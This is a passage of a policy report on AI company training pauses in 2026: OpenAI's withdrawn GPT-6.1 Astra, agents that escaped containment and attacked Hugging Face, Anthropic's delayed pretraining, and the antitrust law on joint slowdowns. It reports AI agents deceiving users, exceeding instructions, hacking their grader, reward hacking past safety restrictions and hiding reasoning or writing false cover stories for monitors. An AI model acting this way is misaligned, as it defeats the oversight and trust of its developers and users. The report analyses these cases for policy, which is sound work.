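### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

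OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. By then it had blocked the route the agent used in September and replaced the training run involved. It had also published safety results on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model in the 6.1 family. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings, deceives users or goes after the decoys from the Hugging Face exercise.

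GPT-6.2 Astra came with stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI said might hinder some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A section title in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), "Blocker Deception", suggests that OpenAI had begun testing specifically for deception. The delay did not make the model less capable. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biological and chemical dangers and AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

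OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it misled users and exceeded its instructions. Stricter safeguards against hacking do little about these problems, since they deal with people who misuse a model. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problems in GPT-6.2 Astra, a lawmaker would want to compare both models' scores on the same tasks, including some that the developers had not used in training.

### What people outside OpenAI could check

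Outsiders could check some of the incidents better than they could check the pauses. METR examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July without payment from OpenAI. Its review did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and repairs. The findings could show how the agents behaved during the attack, but OpenAI was left to judge whether it had fixed the problem.

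Federal agencies could examine their own systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this. As with Amazon's reported warning about Fable 5, another organization gave a more alarming account than the developer did.

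Two outside bodies also tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by Apollo Research, which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute also tested how well people could monitor the model. Astra found two new software flaws, and the software makers who were told about them could judge whether the flaws were real.

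The public cannot see a training run, so people had to take OpenAI's word that its largest run had stopped, that it would otherwise have gone ahead, and that no comparable work continued under another name. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could have settled most of this in a day or two. The withheld model was easier to check because customers could see that they never received it, but OpenAI confirmed its decision to withhold it only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

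### A framework that worked, or controls that failed

OpenAI's supporters can cite the events of 7 August as evidence that its safety process works. A rule written in 2023 described a level of danger that no model had yet reached. When staff found that a model might have reached it, the company tightened security overnight and told the public and the government. It later confirmed the danger. Constantin reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that "we are erring on the side of caution". OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its launch also suggests that the process works.

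The two pauses in training don't fit this account well. Both followed escapes, and neither was triggered by a capability threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the agents that broke in must have been running on models below that rating, which the framework's strictest rules did not cover. The attack happened because agents misbehaved and their environment failed to contain them, and a scale of model capability doesn't measure either problem.

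OpenAI more or less conceded this on 18 August, when it wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had already had a milder warning. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how it suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks because the model had failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after writing new tests and adding monitoring.

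OpenAI's Preparedness Framework worked for the danger it described, and the company improvised when something else went wrong. The improvised measures were substantial, and some were better than the written ones, but they came after the break-in at Hugging Face. A law that copied the framework would have required precautions for Astra in August but nothing special for the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. To catch problems like the July attack, legislators need to require developers to report escapes and near misses, whatever the model's rating.

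Policymakers should also be cautious about rivals that don't pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests that summer, it disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of containment and reached real systems, 北京商报 reports. The fact that Anthropic hadn't paused was therefore very weak evidence, at the time, that its containment had held.

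It is harder to tell how much OpenAI gave up. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, since engineers and expensive chips stood idle or did other work while competitors carried on. But the company kept selling its existing models, and on 29 September, during the pause, it added a section about dots, its new always-on agents, to GPT-6 Astra's system card, according to OpenAI's change log (2026). Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably set the company back more. Depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for the next Astra model. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing how much computing time it lost, and an auditor could confirm the figure.

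Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, who was unimpressed by the idea of slowing down, told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talked about it, the less change people saw. He wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries. Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached that decision. They disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves, but a government could satisfy both by requiring the company to show an independent examiner the test results behind each decision to stop and the evidence behind each decision to start again.

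## Anthropic's delayed training run, November 2026

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed escapes by its models, and Anthropic had a similar pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 1 September 2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

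On 30 November, in an essay that also proposed five principles for legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was unusual because, by his account, no safety or security incident had prompted it, nor any "credible concern" that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide.

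### Four measures that the press ran together

The training delay was one of four measures in the essay, and news reports often confused them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treated the postponed training run and a paused release as the same. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the separate measures but described the six-week delay as a delay to the release. Eadicicco led with the release pause, while the Associated Press led with training in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a story carried by ABC News.

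| What Anthropic held back | Its stated reason | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given, and it may already have ended |
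| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | To take a first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve AI | 14 days after the model's training |

The first two measures must concern different models, because a company cannot withhold from customers a model it has not begun to train. The six-week delay applies to the start of training, not to the release of a finished model. Training would start in January at the earliest and can take months, so the delay does not imply a January launch.

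Misuse classifiers are filters that read users' requests and the model's answers, and block exchanges that look like help with a cyberattack or a weapon. They protect the public from users who misuse a model, but they would do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside Anthropic. Limits on internal deployment address that danger.

It is hard to say how much the release pause withheld. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), an automated digest of press coverage, reports, citing CNBC, that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. If the pause began after those launches, it withheld successors to models that were only a few weeks old. If it began before the launches, at least part of the pause was already over when Amodei described it.

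Under the fourth and most precise measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety research and the previous model for anything. Anthropic presumably decides which models advance the frontier. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait his own company has adopted.

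Anthropic also moved staff to safety work. Amodei wrote that in recent months dozens of technical staff had left its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (inference means running finished models) to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of joining them. The engineers Anthropic moved before September came largely from product teams and could return once they met their criteria. The later group comes from the teams that build the models and has no return date, so moving it should slow the company more. But Anthropic had also given some pretraining researchers security work before September, so the two counts may overlap, and neither measures what share of the model-building teams has left.

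### What employees told Axios

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

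The sources gave two technical reasons. First, a more capable model finds more ways to earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models were showing less of that reasoning, hiding it altogether or writing a false "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. A company that depends on this reasoning for monitoring could miss the behaviour it most needs to catch.

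Some people at the companies thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted to stop training new models, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of "a recent model" to allow for more security.

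Amodei's essay is mostly about what Anthropic would do and the standard it wanted to reach. The employees described how the existing models behaved, which is closer to what a lawmaker needs to know. Their account also shows how narrow Amodei's denial is. He said that no incident caused the delay, but a model can deceive its monitors in a test without causing an incident. Anthropic could have postponed training because of alarming test results it saw in October and still truthfully said that no incident was responsible.

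The *Axios* report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't say how many employees at each company share the fear. Employees who think the models are under control also have less reason to call a reporter. Two dozen people may be repeating the same few test results, which would make their accounts much weaker evidence than two dozen separate findings.

Outsiders can check part of the employees' account, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, so there is little doubt that the companies' internal models surpass their public ones. The Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated, shows that at least one company had failed to contain unreleased models. Outsiders have not verified whether the newest models are harder to control than those were. The account is a good reason to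 demand the test results, but it is too vague to justify a particular restriction without them.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. According to ABC News, METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

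A delay sets a developer back less if its competitors are delayed too. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post, pointed out that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about the same amount of time that autumn. Anthropic could therefore lose six weeks and remain in about the same position relative to its main American rival.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic could meanwhile use the chips reserved for pretraining to do that later training, run experiments or serve customers. According to AiSeek, TechCrunch reported that smaller research projects would continue.

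Suppose, with invented figures, that a week of pretraining is worth 100 units to the company and a week of the next best use of the same chips is worth 80. A six-week delay then loses the company 120 units, not 600, because the chips can still be used for other work. If that work is worth 95 units a week, the loss falls to 30. Outsiders do not know these values, so they cannot judge the size of the sacrifice from the length of the delay.

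Lying about the delay would have been risky for Anthropic. The people who were about to run the training would know if it had gone ahead, and Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expected that someone would then blow the whistle. Anthropic had also become a public company, so investors could sue for fraud if it knowingly made a false statement about its next product. These risks make it likely that Anthropic really did postpone a large training run, but they are much weaker evidence of its reasons. Few people would risk their jobs to reveal that a real delay was also convenient for the company.

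Anthropic's share price gave no sign that the delay was a sacrifice. The shares had started trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and had fallen below their $83 offer price during the following week, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Investors may have decided that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that a company with a reputation for caution would suffer less from regulation. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

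Amodei could not have counted on that reaction, so the delay may have been a real risk even though it paid off. Still, the rise weakens any claim that investors punish restraint. If they reward such announcements, other newly listed companies will have a reason to make them, and lawmakers should expect more of them from companies that have no safety concerns.

### What the share prospectus had already disclosed

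On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that day that the filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. Anthropic delayed the training to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The filing also warned investors that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

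This may be the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. Both concerned pretraining, lasted more than a month, and were meant to protect the weights. The dates fit less well, because Amodei's delay ran from November to January and a document filed in October would have had to describe it in advance. If his delay lasted exactly six weeks, it cannot have begun before 20 November. The delay that Anthropic's spokesperson discussed with *Axios* on 24 November also concerned "a recent model", whereas Amodei wrote about the next one.

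If there was only one delay, the timing of the essay looks less suspicious, because people who bought shares on 19 November could already have read about the delay. But Amodei would then have presented as news something the company had told its investors in October. If there were two, Anthropic had postponed pretraining twice within a few months because its security was not good enough, which is more worrying than either delay alone. Regulators would then want to know whether the company had already decided on the second delay when it sold its shares.

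The prospectus is the more credible of the two documents. US law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue a company over an important false statement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An optimistic blog post doesn't carry a comparable legal risk. But companies also list as many possible setbacks as they can in a prospectus, because it is harder to sue over a risk they have disclosed. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that a delay happened, but weak evidence that Anthropic considered the danger serious.

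Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the rest of the filing much less cautious than Amodei's essays. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier development on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. The November measures go somewhat further than the filing, since Anthropic took them without waiting for anyone else. However, the company adopted only a short version of the wait that would slow its plan to use AI to build better AI.

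### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a computer model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic would lose so little time because its research would continue during the delay.

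The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model instead of one. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's latest model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rest on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

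The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay that model by 84 days. He assumed, generously to Amodei, that no progress happens during the waits. He compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Häggström thinks that a company which believes it might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

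Those estimates count days of delay, which is a fair test of whether the measures slow AI down, but they leave out the security reason Anthropic gave for delaying pretraining. If Anthropic had trained the model in November with weak security, thieves could have had access to it until security improved. A six-week delay could be worth a great deal if security is much better by the end, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, but it would be worth almost nothing if security stays the same. Lawmakers would learn more from an inspection of Anthropic's security in January than from the length of the pause.

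### Telling a safety pause from an ordinary delay

AI companies often miss their release dates for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That summer OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his researchers had done something unexpected and that the result would be worth the wait. In July he said the company needed time for more safety tests. Both delays looked the same to customers, who couldn't use the model and had only Altman's statements to explain why.

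An ordinary delay can involve the same work as a safety pause. According to AiSeek, Ars Technica reported that Anthropic wanted to use the time partly to replace things it depended on outside suppliers for. Replacing them may close a way in for thieves, but it is also the kind of infrastructure work that delays any large computing project. An engineer might record it as a security upgrade, a supplier problem or both, and a chief executive explaining the missed date can choose the description that sounds best.

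A company is also more likely to announce a delay it can attribute to caution than one caused by a disappointing model, which it has good reason to keep quiet. Announced delays will therefore seem more motivated by safety than delays in general, even if every announcement is accurate. A lawmaker's estimate depends on how often Anthropic would have announced a delay like this one if its only problem had been, say, a late shipment of chips. Amodei's record suggests it would rarely have done so, but nobody outside the company can say how rarely.

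The company's own records could answer most of these questions.

| Question | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Had Anthropic planned to start in November? | Training plans and chip reservations dated before the decision |
| Could it have started then? | Delivery and test records for the chips, and evidence that the data and code were ready |
| Why did it wait? | Minutes or messages from the decision, with the security and alignment findings that staff discussed |
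| What did the chips do instead? | Computing logs by project from November to January |
| What has to improve before training starts? | Written restart conditions, and the test results that meet them |
| Why did it pause releases? | Classifier scores, and the standard they failed to meet |
| Is it observing the 14-day wait? | Logs of which models each research team used, and for what |

Evidence about whether Anthropic was ready to start the run matters most. If the chips, data and code were all in place in November and Anthropic still waited, caution is by far the most likely explanation.

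The dates of documents also matter, because a developer can write a safety memo after its schedule has already slipped. Some of the best evidence would come from records that Anthropic does not control, such as its chip suppliers' delivery records and its cloud providers' booking records. Restart conditions are useful only if Anthropic wrote them down before it saw the results. Otherwise it could set the security standard in January to match whatever it had built by then.

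## The proposal for companies to slow down together

When Anthropic postponed its training run in November 2026, its rivals could continue theirs. Amodei had tried to solve this problem in September by proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow down together. The heads of three rival companies agreed with him within hours, and four consumers sued within a week.

### Why one company's restraint may not be enough

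Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies compete for a market worth 100 units. They split it evenly if they develop at the same pace, but a company that races while the other slows down takes 80. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies through lawsuits, lost customers or a political crackdown. Each company's expected loss from an accident is 5 units if neither races, 20 if one does and 30 if both do. The table shows each company's share of the market minus its expected loss.

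| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| Company A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 60 instead of 45 if B slows down, and 20 instead of nothing if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 20 each, when they could have had 45 each by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain that no developer could be confident the others would pause.

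A greater danger changes the companies' incentives. If the expected loss to each company is 40 when one races and 50 when both do, a company racing alone is left with 40, less than the 45 it would get by slowing down alongside its rival. Neither company then wants to race unless the other does, so each mainly needs proof that the other has slowed down. Anthropic took roughly this position in June 2026, when its research institute wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

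How much law a joint slowdown needs therefore depends partly on how much the companies fear an accident. If they fear one enough, inspectors who can confirm what each company is doing might suffice; otherwise, somebody has to punish racing. With the figures in the table, a fine of more than 20 units would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did.

Real companies have a little more freedom than these two. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own in 2026, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. But those delays lasted weeks, and a company that waited a year would be selling an old model against much better ones. The table also leaves out the public. Harm to other people affects the companies' choices only to the extent that it also hurts the companies, so the pace that is best for both companies may be too fast for everyone else.

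### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei wanted developers to improve their models more slowly rather than stop training, so that they had time to make each model safe and outside evaluators had time to confirm it. Employees of leading developers had already supported the idea in July, when they asked the US government to back international work on the means to carry it out. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

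Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he now thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

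Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the later break-in at Hugging Face, in which, he noted, OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

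Amodei's argument is strongest on what researchers can learn from current models. It is less certain that those lessons will apply to later models, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. He also says little about what governments could have done with more time in 2023, although his point that a slowdown would give the public time to deliberate was just as true then.

He proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

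1. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment during training as well as afterwards. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies, though critics question whether METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is independent enough.
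2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

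A worried company needs proof that a rival has slowed down before it slows down too, and evaluators could provide that proof. A company can let evaluators in without making any agreement with its competitors, but the proposal's second step requires competitors to make the kind of agreement that is most suspect under US law.

### What competition law says about a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they hold a few kinds illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one.

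Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams must cooperate for a league to exist, but it still struck the limit down. AI developers would struggle to use that exception, since each can build a model without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that followed a failed safety test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly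 on people who had never bought anything from the companies.

The suspicion has good historical grounds. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. They were accused of holding back a technology that protected people, whereas AI developers would be holding back one that might harm them. But a legislator who isn't part of the companies' discussions may not be able to tell which is happening.

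A joint pause can take several forms. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, the other developers are told and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of the scheme with the legal risk of a law.

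| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, and a court might condemn it per se |
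| A statute orders every developer to stop at a set capability threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Features such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a private agreement work, but they would also help to prove in court that the agreement existed. A statute avoids this problem. It also changes the incentives in the two-company example, because it can penalise a company for racing. Felstead considered a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

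### Exemptions and supervised agreements that already exist

Companies can cooperate on safety in many ways without limiting anyone's output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power for safety research. If companies register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge it under antitrust law's rule of reason, and the companies face smaller damages. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's separate research, so it would do little to protect companies that agree to pause.

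The Defense Production Act comes closer to allowing a joint slowdown. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors if it finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials attend the companies' meetings. Companies that follow the agreement in good faith then have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to hold back a product would stretch the law considerably, and the president would have to want a slowdown.

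Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter is easier and quicker to get than a new law, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust specialists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, though many welcomed guidance or review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the debate was about the wrong policy tool and that government should instead regulate developers in advance, because they had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep frontier AI safe.

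### Support from rivals becomes evidence in court

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

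On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that paying subscribers may still have lost out if the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly.

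The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives liking the same essay is not clearly an agreement. Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs more, though companies could work together for weeks on testing without agreeing how fast to develop anything. Whatever the outcome, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing a slowdown in public, where legislators could hear them.

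Coordination also makes each pause harder to interpret, because companies that stop under a pact have not decided independently. If the pact sets the dates in advance, their pauses are not evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would avoid much of this problem, because a failed test triggers each pause and other specialists could examine the result.

### The objection that China would overtake

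President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that China would overtake America if American developers slowed down. The developers could all keep their agreement and still lose to a competitor that never joined it.

Amodei answers that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead, and that his plan includes agreement with authoritarian governments. But in September he wanted an extra year or two, and in November he wrote that the American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeded a year. If only American companies slowed down, delaying dangerous capabilities by a year could use up the entire lead. Chinese developers might slow down too if they depend on copying American models, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

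The objection is much weaker against a delay of weeks or a few months. It also depends on the assumption that the country that builds the most capable model first will be able to control it. If Amodei is right about swarms of agents, a country would gain little from being first to build something its own engineers could not contain. Trump's September agreement with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers is far short of a deal on the pace of AI development, but it suggests that both governments see some common danger.

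### Cartels, moats and rules that suit their authors

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that any company was free to slow down alone. He thought product liability would discipline careless developers well enough, and that an antitrust waiver would create a cartel. He told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended", a remark quoted at the top of The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

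His position is compatible with Trump's worry about China. A company that slows down by itself loses customers mainly to other American companies, but if the whole American industry slowed down, it might lose them to Chinese ones. However, Sacks's advice doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma unless liability is heavy enough to make racing unprofitable. Courts award damages after the harm, victims would have to trace it to a particular model, and most businesses would go bankrupt before they could fully pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei accepts liability law but also wants legislation.

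The cartel charge has more substance. Companies that agreed to improve their models slowly could sell the existing ones for longer and spend less on replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that new regulations would shield established companies from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if the companies asking for regulation also wanted an antitrust exemption, Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

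By October the request seems to have grown. Amodei's essay had mentioned a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for comparing test results would help evaluators and engineers, but a waiver for setting the pace of development would let a handful of companies decide how quickly their customers got better products.

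Critics who favour regulation also objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, though they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

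In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He also objects that Anthropic could revise any of the proposals when they became inconvenient, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying on 29 September that it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

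Karpf is right that a company should not write the rules for its own industry, but he overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The essay calls for governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and Amodei proposed legislation in November. Altman's and Musk's support also weakens the claim that the plan mainly helps Anthropic, because rivals would have had reason to oppose such a plan. Their support fits the cartel charge better, since every established company might gain from less intense competition.

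Karpf also relays a point from Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, that the agency could already be much more aggressive in enforcing the law and holding AI companies liable for harm. This would require no waiver or new statute, so someone who doubts Amodei's motives could support it immediately, though it would not determine how fast anyone may develop the next model.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

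Trump's own response was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

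- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
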